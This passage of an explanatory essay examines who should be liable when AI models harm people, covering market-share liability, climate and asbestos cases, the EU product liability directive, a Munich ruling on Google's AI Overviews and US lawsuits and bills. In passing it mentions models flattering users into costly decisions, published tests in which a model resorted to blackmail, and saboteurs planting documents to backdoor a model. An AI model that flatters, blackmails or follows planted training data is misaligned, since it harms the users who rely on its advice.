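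A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm heard evidence for years, and its judges visited Huaraz. In May 2025 it too ruled against Lliuya, because it found no serious threat to his house. RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) reports that the court's experts put the probability of a flood reaching the house over the next 30 years at 1 percent. Lliuya's own expert argued that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock above the lake, which raised the probability of a flood wave to 10 or even 20 percent. The court did not accept this. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that, without a serious threat to the house, the court did not need to decide how far RWE's emissions had contributed to the melting.

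The court nevertheless accepted that such a claim could succeed in principle. Under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which protects owners against interference with their property, a major emitter might have to help pay for protection in proportion to its emissions. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) reports the court's view that a small but not negligible contribution can create liability, even if the emitter acted lawfully. This part of the ruling does not bind other courts.

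RWE rejects the idea, calling it "an insoluble contradiction" for a state to permit emissions and then impose liability for them. It also points out that other German courts have dismissed similar suits against Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and BMW because the carmakers had complied with the applicable regulations.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice also refused to treat the number of contributors as a complete defense. It concluded that states that breach their climate obligations can be responsible for the resulting harm even though many other states contributed to it. The opinion concerns states rather than companies. Because it requires a breach, it offers less support than the Hamm ruling for making lawful contributors pay.

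Of these examples, RWE's case comes closest to training data because running its power plants was lawful. Paroline had committed a crime, and the companies in Superfund cases had sent away hazardous substances. But RWE's share was far larger than an individual author's would be. To match it, a website would need to have published about 175,000 of the 46 million documents that Tice and colleagues removed. A large forum or news archive might have published that many. The Hamm court's requirement that a contribution be more than negligible would almost certainly exclude a single page.

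Emissions are also much easier to divide. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on warming whichever company emits it, so a company's percentage of the tons reasonably measures its part in the harm. A text about a misbehaving AI has no such fixed effect on a model, so even a publisher with 0.38 percent of the documents could not be assumed to have caused 0.38 percent of the harm, or any harm at all. A text also affects a model only after a developer chooses to train on it, whereas RWE's emissions could affect Peru without any other company's decision.

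## Does market-share liability help when the source cannot be identified?

Nobody doubted that RWE's emissions had added to global warming. In other cases, only one of many possible wrongdoers caused the harm, and nobody can tell which. American courts have sometimes dealt with such cases through *market-share liability*, a doctrine that grew out of a hunting-accident case and makes producers of an identical harmful product pay in proportion to their sales.

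### From two hunters to 200 drug companies

In November 1945 Charles Summers was hunting quail in California with two other men, Tice and Simonson. A bird flew up between them, both men fired toward Summers from 75 yards away, and a pellet hit him in the eye. They had the same type of gun and size of shot, so nobody could tell whose pellet it was. An injured person normally has to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the harm, but each man was only 50 percent likely to have fired the pellet.

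In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to two hunters who had both been negligent toward Summers. Each was liable for the whole damage unless he could show that the pellet was not his. Under the usual rule, both would have escaped liability.

This reasoning depends on there being few suspects, all of them in court. But about 200 companies made DES, a synthetic estrogen sold to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971 to prevent miscarriages. They all used the same formula, and pharmacists often filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. The drug could cause cancer in the women's daughters, but not until at least 10 or 12 years after exposure, when records had disappeared and memories had faded.

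Judith Sindell, whose mother had taken DES, had a malignant bladder tumor removed and needed regular checks for further cancer. She sued eleven companies, and five were still defendants when *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) reached the California Supreme Court. If all 200 makers were equally likely to have supplied her mother's pills, there was only a 2.5 percent chance that one of these five had. The judges agreed that applying the hunters' rule on those odds would be unfair.

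But the judges voted four to three to let the case go ahead, counting sales instead of companies. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six other firms had made 90 percent of the DES on the market. If so, a lawsuit against those firms had only a 10 percent chance of leaving out the real supplier.

The court required that the defendants made the product from an identical formula and that the injured person, through no fault of her own, cannot identify the maker. She must also sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each defendant then pays its market share of the damages, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

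Market-share liability relaxes only the requirement to prove who caused the injury. Sindell still had to show that the companies had done something wrong, such as selling the drug without adequate tests or warnings.

The best argument for market-share liability is that, over many cases, each company pays roughly what it should. Suppose a company sold a fifth of all DES. With perfect records, it would pay all the damages in about a fifth of the cases and nothing in the rest. Under market-share liability, it pays a fifth of the damages in every case, which comes to about the same total. The rule still divides the damages wrongly in almost every individual case, since only one company made any given pill.

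Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. He thought the rule favored DES plaintiffs, who could choose among wealthy companies, over plaintiffs who know who injured them and can recover only if that person is solvent. He also objected that the majority had not said how large a share had to be to count as "substantial." A trial judge later ruled that Squibb's 10 percent of national sales was too small to qualify, as the California Supreme Court's *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc.* (1985) recounts.

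### Who pays for the missing firms?

Suppose a DES daughter has damages of $1 million and sues three firms that hold 40, 30 and 10 percent of the market. The firms that made the remaining 20 percent have gone out of business. The California Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that each defendant pays only its own share, so she would receive $800,000. The court rejected joint and several liability, which would have let her collect the full million from the firm with 10 percent. It also refused to inflate the defendants' shares to total 100 percent.

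Washington State's courts instead start by presuming that the defendants have equal market shares adding up to 100 percent. A firm that proves a smaller share pays only that share of the damages, and the firms that cannot prove theirs divide the rest.

| Rule | Firm with 40% | Firm with 30% | Firm with 10% | Plaintiff receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
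| Inflated shares, which California rejected | $500,000 | $375,000 | $125,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Washington, if only the smallest firm can prove its share | $450,000 | $450,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| California, if the largest firm proves the pills were not its own | $0 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| New York, with the same proof | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |

The last row follows from *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), a New York Court of Appeals decision. Nearly 500 DES cases were pending in New York, and the judges wanted a rule that would work for all of them. California had spent years trying to calculate market shares for smaller areas before settling on national figures, so New York used the national market from the start. The judges admitted that a firm's payments would therefore not match the injuries its pills had caused in New York. They justified the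 shares as a measure of the risk each firm had created for the public at large.

On that basis, a firm that had sold DES for use in pregnancy could not escape liability by proving that it had not made a particular woman's pills. The New York Court of Appeals called such an escape a "windfall", because making a pill with a memorable shape does not make a firm less to blame. Judge Mollen, dissenting in part, would have released firms that could prove they had not made the pills and held the others jointly and severally liable. The majority replied that a small firm might then owe the full damages in every case merely because its pills looked ordinary.

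One argument for New York's refusal to let firms prove their innocence does not depend on blaming them for risk alone. If firms can escape individual claims while their share of the remaining claims stays fixed, they pay too little overall. Suppose a firm with 40 percent of the market faces 100 equal claims, and its pills caused 40 of the injuries. If it pays 40 percent of every claim, it pays for the equivalent of 40 injuries. If it can prove in 30 cases that the pills were not its own, it pays nothing in those cases and 40 percent in the other 70, the equivalent of only 28 injuries. To make it pay for all 40, courts would have to raise its share in the remaining cases to about 57 percent.

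### Products that were not identical enough

Courts have seldom applied market-share liability to anything but DES. In *Write This Down*, a survey of the American cases, Page (2019) traces most of the refusals to the requirement that the products be identical. Manufacturers used asbestos in many products and in different proportions, so a company's sales did not measure the danger it had created. Paint makers likewise used different amounts of lead pigment. Breast implants differed in design, and smokers could be expected to know which brand they had smoked.

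New York's highest court refused to extend market-share liability to handguns in 2001, in *Hamilton v. Beretta*. Guns are not identical, and investigators can often identify the manufacturer. The plaintiffs also blamed the companies for marketing practices that fed the illegal gun trade, but these practices differed between companies, so a company with 20 percent of the sales might have done much more or much less than 20 percent of the damage.

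A few courts have allowed market-share claims over products that were not identical. In 1991 Hawaii's highest court allowed a claim by a man who had contracted HIV from a blood-clotting product, although only the batches from infected donors were dangerous. A California appeals court allowed one in 1992 against makers of brake pads that contained similar amounts of the same kind of asbestos. In 2005 Wisconsin's highest court allowed a claim against makers of lead pigment, but the state legislature responded by limiting such claims to chemically and physically identical products. Ohio and Georgia have banned market-share claims against manufacturers.

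Courts have also extended market-share liability to MTBE, a gasoline additive that polluted groundwater. Gasoline from many refiners mixes in pipelines and storage tanks, so a leak may contain some of each refiner's product. A federal court in New York reasoned in 2005 that every refiner whose gasoline was in the mixture could therefore be liable. In 2015 New Hampshire's highest court upheld a $236 million verdict against ExxonMobil, based on its roughly 29 percent share of the state's gasoline market.

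### The English approach to asbestos

English courts reached a similar position without using sales. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered workers who had developed mesothelioma after several employers negligently exposed them to asbestos. Medical experts could not determine which employer's fibers had caused the cancer. The judges held that each employer was liable if it had materially increased the worker's risk of the disease.

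That left open how much each employer owed. In *Barker* (2006), the same court held that each should pay in proportion to the risk it had created, which depended mainly on how long and how heavily it had exposed the worker. As in California, the victim would lose the share owed by any insolvent employer, and many employers were insolvent. Parliament found this unacceptable and passed the Compensation Act 2006 less than three months later. The act makes each negligent employer liable for all of a mesothelioma victim's damages, though an employer that pays can seek contribution from the others.

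*Barker* still applies to some other diseases. In 2016 the Court of Appeal applied it in the case of a man who died of lung cancer after working with asbestos for several employers. The six employers his family sued were together responsible for about 35 percent of his exposure, so they paid about 35 percent of the damages.

The English employers had a weaker objection to liability than the DES makers, because each employer had exposed the worker to asbestos, whereas most DES makers had never supplied a given woman's mother with anything. The English courts also did not need to define a market, because they looked at each employer's conduct toward the worker.

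### Several companies, one unidentified model

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, proposes market-share liability for harms caused by AI when nobody can tell which company is responsible. A few large companies dominate the industry, so an injured person could easily sue the makers of a substantial share of its products. Their models rely on similar methods, and some harms may appear only years later, as with the drug DES. Lior mentions AI-assisted gene editing and facial recognition as possible examples.

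Lior also draws on a moral argument that companies in an industry learn from one another's products and follow the same safety standards, so all of them are partly responsible for a flawed product. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Sindell's lawyers. The DES makers had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but the court regarded this as normal in any industry and not as a common plan to do wrong. It adopted market shares because a firm's share of sales indicated how likely it was to have made the pills.

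A company's share of the AI market is a worse guide to whether its model caused the harm. Suppose a health website publishes a dangerous dosage that an AI model wrote, a reader takes it, and the website has no record of which of two companies' models it used. Company A's model writes 60 percent of the health articles the two models produce and makes this kind of error once in a million articles. Company B's writes 40 percent and makes it three times in a million. By market share, A would owe 60 percent of the damages. But in every million articles the two models produce, A's makes 0.6 such errors and B's makes 1.2, so the probability that B's model wrote the dangerous dosage is two-thirds.

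In general, if m is a company's share of the relevant output and h is its model's rate of harmful errors, the company's share should be

m_i · h_i / Σ (m_j · h_j)

where the sum covers all the companies whose models might have been the source. If the error rates are all the same, as they were for DES, this reduces to market share. They are unlikely to be the same for AI models, even models trained on much the same web text, because developers use that text differently. Measuring each company's error rate would require tests that the companies might dispute for years. The injured reader would also still have to prove that each company had been careless or had sold a defective product, since even a carefully made model sometimes errs.

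The requirement that the products be identical is easiest to meet when many companies run copies of the same downloadable model, because the copies can match exactly. But if the fault lies in the model itself, the injured person can usually identify its developer and sue it directly. Market shares would matter only if the developer were bankrupt or out of reach, and the companies running the copies had also been negligent, for instance by ignoring a published warning. Page leaves open a similar question about 3D printing, in which many people print identical dangerous objects from one company's blueprint.

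Cases with no identifiable source may also be rare. People usually know which chatbot they used, and their account often contains a record of the conversation. The doctrine is more likely to help people who were never customers, such as the website's reader or the target of a fraudulent message that some model wrote.

### A model statute

Page wants legislatures to settle these questions in advance, and offers a model statute that mostly follows New York's approach. The statute applies only if every unit of the product is physically or chemically identical and the injured person has tried diligently to identify the maker. That person has to name only one manufacturer, which can then bring in its competitors. Each company pays only its own share of the damages, based on the national market, and courts may not award punitive damages. A company can leave the case by showing that it was not selling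 the product at the relevant time, but not by showing that it did not make the unit that caused the harm.

One of Page's arguments for the national market involves two companies that supply two pharmacies. Company A supplies 90 percent of the first pharmacy's DES and 10 percent of the second's, and one customer of each pharmacy has a daughter who sues. The second pharmacy's records have burned, so a court that considers each pharmacy separately presumes equal shares there. Company A pays 90 percent of one claim and 50 percent of the other, or 70 percent overall, although it supplied only half the DES. The error comes from guessing the shares when records are missing, since with complete records the local method would also have produced the correct 50 percent.

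The statute would probably not cover most AI models, because different companies' models are not identical. Even for exact copies of one model, judges would have to decide whether software can be "physically identical".

Lior hopes that market-share liability would encourage AI companies to keep track of the products they release, but Page's statute would weaken that incentive too. Under the California rule, companies would have a strong reason to keep track, because a company whose logs proved that its model had not written a harmful text would owe nothing. Under Page's statute, such proof would help the company only if it also identified the model that had written the text, since the injured person would then have to sue the company responsible.

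### Why small contributors do not fit

Market-share liability fits training data poorly because pages of text, unlike DES pills, are not interchangeable. One page may teach a model to deceive, another may teach it to recognize deception, and most have no noticeable effect. If writers paid according to the amount of text they supplied, someone who wrote a long encyclopedia article would owe more than someone who wrote a short set of instructions for fraud.

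There is also no market to measure. Writers did not sell their pages to the people the model later harmed, and most never sold them to the developer either. A page's share of the training data depends on what else the developer collected and how often it used each source, so a writer's share could rise even if the writer did nothing new. If an injured person sued over a substantial share, say half of the roughly 46 million documents that Tice and colleagues removed, they would have to name everyone who wrote those 23 million documents.

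The uncertainty also differs from that in Sindell's case, where a single company made the pills that injured her and the others had no part in her injury. Market-share liability spreads the risk of choosing the wrong company. When a model flatters a user into a bad decision, usually many authors and raters each influenced the model slightly, and some may have made it less likely to flatter, so identifying them all would not settle how much each one owes.

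The mixed gasoline in the MTBE cases is a closer comparison, since every refiner's product was in the tank. But an author's share of the text does not measure the author's part in the harm, even roughly, the way a refiner's share of the gasoline or a power company's share of emissions does. The refiners had also sold a product they allegedly knew was dangerous. Everyone who has had to pay under these doctrines, from the hunters to the English employers, had done something wrong or supplied a defective product, and few web authors have done either.

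### Paying for the risk one created

A possible repair is to divide liability by risk instead of market share. Wisconsin's highest court took this approach to DES in *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984) because it thought market shares would be too hard to prove. Each company was liable in proportion to the risk it had created for the particular plaintiff. The jury could consider the company's market share, but also whether it had tested the drug, warned doctors or kept selling DES after it should have known of the danger. The New York Court of Appeals considered this the most refined approach but declined to use it, because juries would have had to judge scores of companies afresh in hundreds of cases.

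The approach could work for companies that supply training data. Suppose four firms supply 40, 30, 10 and 20 percent of a developer's preference data. Raters at the first firm choose the flattering answer 1 percentage point more often than they should, those at the second 2 points, and those at the third 12 points. The fourth firm's raters have no bias. Multiplying each firm's share of the data by its bias gives its contribution to the bias of the whole collection.

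| Supplier | Share of the data | Bias in points | Addition to the overall bias | Share of a $1 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | $182,000 |
| Second firm | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | $273,000 |
| Third firm | 10% | 12 | 1.2 | $545,000 |
| Fourth firm | 20% | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The third firm supplied the least data but owes the most, which is reasonable if its managers told raters to favor flattery or ignored signs that raters were favoring it. The calculation requires a sample of each firm's work and a standard for what the raters should have chosen, but nobody has to trace a harmful answer to a particular comparison. It also leaves out the developer, which mixed the data and decided how strongly to train on it. If a jury assigned 70 percent of the fault to the developer, the suppliers would divide the remaining $300,000, and the third firm would owe about $164,000.

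The method fails for individual raters because one person's slight bias is very hard to tell from chance. A court that charged raters according to their own figures would often be charging them for chance variation. A firm's bias is much easier to establish, and the firm can correct it by changing its instructions.

Web authors are a further difficulty because nobody can estimate in advance the risk that an ordinary page creates. A rule based on risk would suit the unusual case of someone who plants documents to create a backdoor. But without a fault requirement, the same rule could also make Arthur C. Clarke's heirs liable for the risk created by his portrayal of HAL 9000.

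## Why does the law on AI look to developers and not to contributors?

The newest legal rules on AI would not hold Clarke's heirs responsible. They apply first to the company that built or sold the system, and mostly don't cover the people whose text it was trained on.

### Europe's new product liability law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires EU member states to pass matching laws on defective products. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

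The directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this behavior causes. Pointing out that nobody programmed a model to misbehave therefore does little to protect its developer from liability.

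Another recital excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. The author of a web page is therefore not a manufacturer. The directive does not apply to a website that publishes a recipe calling for a poisonous plant, but it may apply to the developer of a chatbot that learns the recipe and recommends it.

Several companies can be liable for the same damage. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative, and if there is neither, from the firm that stores and ships the product. Liability is joint and several, so the injured person can collect full compensation from any one of them.

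The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The user who lost $70,000 on a flattering model's investment advice would have no claim under it, while someone who took a dangerous dose of medicine on a model's advice might have one.

An injured person can rarely explain how a model came to give bad advice. Courts must presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The company can still try to disprove it. The recitals mention a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. An injured person can therefore win without finding out which pages or ratings caused the model's mistake.

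### Whose words are in an AI summary?

In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests. The AI Overview, a summary that Google generates in addition to the usual links, answered that the publisher was a scam and described how it supposedly lured customers into subscriptions. The summary had confused the publisher with other companies.

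The publisher and a related company sued. In a judgment dated 28 May, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and made connections that none of the linked pages made. They reasoned that only Google could influence the algorithms, and that it could have checked the overview against the linked pages without contacting their authors.

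The judges also considered what would happen if Google were responsible only for obvious violations. The publisher could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because they had never made the false claims. Under that rule, the publisher might have nobody to sue over a claim that was false but not obviously so.

The pages in this case were Google search results, not training data. The reasoning applies at least as well to training data, whose authors are even further removed from what the model produces. An author who had defamed the publisher on a web page would still be liable for that page, but not for a new claim that a model made up.

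The judgment is an order to stop, not an award of damages. It rests partly on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which does not require fault and which Lliuya also relied on against RWE.

Google responded that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). This defense is weak when the linked pages did not contain the information. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that the company would appeal.

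Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this approach and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm (the Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice). But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin court that disagreed. Four days after the Munich judgment, it rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. The judges thought users see such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and did not treat them as the search company's own commercial statements.

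### American lawsuits and bills

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European directive, so injured people rely mainly on state tort law. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in California. They blame, among other things, the flattering style of GPT-4o. Users' ratings had probably contributed to that style, but the parents did not sue any users.

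*How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes a suit in which a woman named St. Clair alleges that xAI's chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued only the company, although those users had done far more to harm her than any rater or web author.

Senators Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would set a uniform federal rule making developers liable for defective AI systems even if they had taken all possible care. It defines a system's design to include the selection of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer that trained on a harmful forum would therefore be responsible for choosing it. Unlike the European directive, the bill also covers financial and reputational harm.

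In California, *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill that added this section, found no case in which such a defense had succeeded. It gives a Canadian example of a failed attempt, in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

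Business groups worried that California's rule would keep out relevant evidence about an AI system. The final text allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A developer cannot blame its model, but it can still argue to a jury that a data supplier, a saboteur or a user was partly at fault.

Developers might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information someone else provided. It protects a forum's owner when a visitor posts a lie, but it is a poor fit when a model writes a new sentence. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) compares AI summaries to newspaper articles, because the system rewrites other people's words instead of passing them on.

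### Why authors are hard to sue

American law protects authors more directly than developers. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, including the power of courts to award damages for it. Judges have also been reluctant to apply product liability to ideas.

In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court ruled that they could not recover damages from the American publisher. It held that product liability law covers a book's physical pages but not its ideas, and the judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The court also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The judges added that software might be a product if it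 fails to do what its designers intended. The European directive later drew much the same line between software and information.

If a court will not make a publisher compensate readers who were harmed by following its book, an author is even less likely to be held liable to someone who never read the text but was harmed by a model trained on it. Making authors liable for what models learn would also affect far more than AI. Novelists would have to avoid writing about murderers, and safety researchers would risk liability by describing how a model deceived its testers.

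The protection has limits, and people can still be liable for defamation. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its instructions. For the purposes of the case, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. Someone who plants documents to make a model harm people would be in a similar position, since they would be using the documents to cause harm and not to tell readers anything.

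### Teflon, ratings and raters

Firms that sell ratings or labeled examples cannot rely on authors' protections as easily, because they make their data for use in AI systems. The closest American rules concern suppliers of components and raw materials. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design and that integration made the product defective. A supplier is not liable merely because a manufacturer put a sound component to a bad use.

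The chemical company DuPont, for example, sold Teflon to Vitek, a Texas firm that used it in jaw implants. The implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so many patients sued DuPont. Courts generally ruled in DuPont's favor, because Teflon was a sound material with many uses and Vitek had decided to use it in jaws. But fighting the lawsuits was expensive, and some suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers. In 1998 Congress made it easier for such suppliers to get these suits dismissed early.

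Ordinary web text is like Teflon in this respect. *2001* is not defective as a novel, and it is the developer who decides to train a model on it.

Paid ratings are made for a narrower purpose. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies the component rules to AI, including to sellers of pre-labeled data. It proposes weighing factors such as each company's expertise, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use, how much the supplier took part in what went wrong, and the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient.

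Suppose a developer orders neutral ratings, and the supplier's raters favor flattery by 12 percentage points. There is a good argument that the ratings are a defective component, because they are not what the developer ordered. If the developer told raters to reward warmth above accuracy, the ratings may be exactly what it ordered, and the fault may lie in the developer's design. The European directive gives the supplier a defense in that case, because a component maker is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The supplier would be in a weaker position if its engineers had also helped decide how strongly to train on the ratings.

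It is unclear whether either system would treat a file of ratings as a component. The European definition covers intangible items, but the exclusion of information might also apply to ratings. If it does, the injured person could still claim from the developer, which would have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover any of the money.

An individual rater sells labor, not a product, so the component rules do not apply to them. If the firm sells defective data, it is liable as the seller whether its raters were employees or freelancers, even though employers are usually not liable for the negligence of independent contractors. An injured person could still try to sue a rater for negligence, but would have to show that this rater's carelessness caused the harm. That would be hard even if the rater knowingly approved a lethal dose, because one rating among thousands usually changes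 very little.

### Why the developer is a sensible place to put the cost

The developer is the only participant that can examine all the data together and test the trained model. Legal economists use the term *cheapest cost avoider* for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a test for sycophancy costs $2 million and would prevent $30 million of harm. A developer that must pay for the harm has good reason to run the test. If a court divided the $30 million among 46 million web authors, each would owe about 65 cents and none could run the test.

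The developer also profits from the model, and if it keeps the revenue while others bear the losses, it has too little reason to make the model safer. Schneier makes a related point about companies that use AI to deal with the public. A company that hires people to write its summaries is liable for their mistakes, so excusing it when software writes the summaries would reward it for replacing its staff.

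A developer, unlike a blogger, can spread the cost through its prices or an insurance policy. Divided among 100 million users, the $30 million comes to 30 cents each. Insurance has limits, though, because one flaw in a popular model could harm many people and bring in all their claims at once. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that how much liability is reasonable should depend partly on the availability of insurance.

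An injured person can also usually find the developer, whereas thousands of forum users may be known only by nicknames. The European rules on importers and representatives give people someone to sue even when the developer is abroad.

None of these reasons requires anyone at the developer to deserve blame.

### Should developers pay when they were careful?

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agrees that tort law should govern developers but prefers negligence to liability without fault. One reason is that much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer. Suppose a model would bring society $100 million in benefits, including $20 million for the developer, but cause $30 million in harm even with reasonable precautions. Releasing it would leave society $70 million better off. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would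 lose $10 million and might not release it. Under negligence law, the developer would owe nothing if it had taken reasonable care.

The drawback is that the people who suffered the $30 million in harm would receive nothing from the developer. They may not be the people who benefited, so society's overall gain may not make up for their losses.

Negligence can also be hard to prove when the developer has most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "malfunction doctrine", which would let an injured person take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. Blackmail would qualify easily, but flattery is a harder case because people often flatter one another without breaking the law.

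Ramakrishnan would also extend developers' duty of care to some economic and emotional harm, but only where the model's behavior resembles serious human wrongdoing. The duty would probably apply if a model cheated someone out of $70,000, but might not if it merely praised a foolish investment.

Abraham and Sharkey doubt that one rule can suit every use of AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the setting and the type of harm. They also think people exaggerate the difficulty of seeing inside a model. A court can often judge whether a company acted reasonably or a product's design was defective without knowing how the model reached a particular answer.

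The European directive is stricter than negligence but does not hold developers liable for every defect. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect even with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Member states may remove this defense for particular types of product. The defense would not help a developer whose model is sycophantic, because researchers have studied sycophancy for years. A developer that released a model in 2022 might have had a better argument about behavior learned from stories of evil AIs, but that argument is much weaker since Turner, Tice and others published their work.

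This defense gives companies a reason not to look for new kinds of fault, since the first to look may produce the knowledge that defeats its own defense. Ramakrishnan warns more generally that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Anthropic's published blackmail tests helped it and others understand the problem, but they could also help someone who sues the company. Courts can order a company to hand over test results only if it ran the tests. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation as well as liability, with government bodies or neutral experts empowered to make sure developers investigate.

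### Small developers, saboteurs and users

Strict liability is hardest on small developers, who may have little money and no insurance. The European directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and contributing to such software does not make someone liable either. If a hobbyist publishes a model for free and a company builds it into a medical product, an injured patient can claim from the company but not from the hobbyist. Software that is free of charge isn't exempt if a company supplies it as part of its business or in exchange for personal data.

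Small commercial software firms receive a more limited protection. A larger manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from them if the software proves defective. The injured person can still claim from either company. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer is broader and includes people who design or code an AI system for personal use.

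*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard proposal that would be more lenient toward low-risk open models. The proposal compares them to wild foxes, which had no owners but were tolerated by medieval English law because, unlike wolves, they posed little risk. Thousands of developers may copy and change such a model, so no single organization controls every version. The original creator could still be liable for knowingly sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. The same standard would be reasonable for small contributors.

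Another worry is that saboteurs will escape responsibility if injured people can sue the developer. Under the European directive, a third party's role in causing the damage does not reduce the liability of a manufacturer whose product is defective. If planted documents make a medical chatbot recommend a dangerous dose, the developer may have to pay the patient in full. But national law can let the developer recover the money from the saboteur, and the developer is better placed than the patient to trace the documents. The prospect of repaying the developer will not deter a saboteur who is anonymous or has no money, so criminal law is still needed.

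The same approach can work for users who steer a model into harming others. The AI LEAD Act would hold them liable as developers if their intentional misuse of the system caused the harm. In a case like St. Clair's, it makes sense for the company to pay if it could have blocked the requests. Its account records may also identify the users who made them, which would help it recover some of the money. But if users are partly at fault for their own injuries, the European directive allows a court to reduce or refuse their compensation.

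### When there is nobody to sue

Recovering money from other wrongdoers does not help if the developer is bankrupt or nobody is liable. The AI LEAD Act would partly solve this by letting the injured person claim from a company that uses the model if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. That company could then seek reimbursement from the developer.

The European directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. A fund could pay people harmed by a defect that nobody could have discovered, a hobbyist's free model, or the product of a company that has closed.

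American vaccine policy provides a precedent. In the 1980s lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market, so Congress created a fund that pays people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose finances the fund, at 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against. If AI companies paid a similar charge of 10 cents a year per user, a billion users would bring in $100 million a year, and web authors and raters would pay nothing.

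The drawback of a flat charge is that careful and careless developers pay the same. The fund could charge more to developers with poor safety records, or sue careless developers to recover what it paid out.

Deciding whom to compensate would be harder. The vaccine program has a table of injuries and presumes that a vaccine caused them if they appear within a certain time. Drawing up such a table for bad advice would be difficult, because people also make bad investments and take the wrong medicine without consulting a model. A fund could start with physical injuries where a record of the conversation shows what the model recommended.

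## Would tracking the origin of training data change the answer?

A saved conversation shows what a model told an injured person, but not where the model learned it. Part of the case for making developers pay is that injured people can seldom identify who supplied the training data behind the advice. If they could trace bad advice to its sources, those suppliers might be held responsible after all.

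Tracking can mean keeping a *provenance record*, which documents where a piece of training data came from and how the developer handled it. It can also mean *training-data attribution*, which estimates how much each training example affected a given behavior. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, and use "traceability" for the ability to link a model's outputs to its source data.

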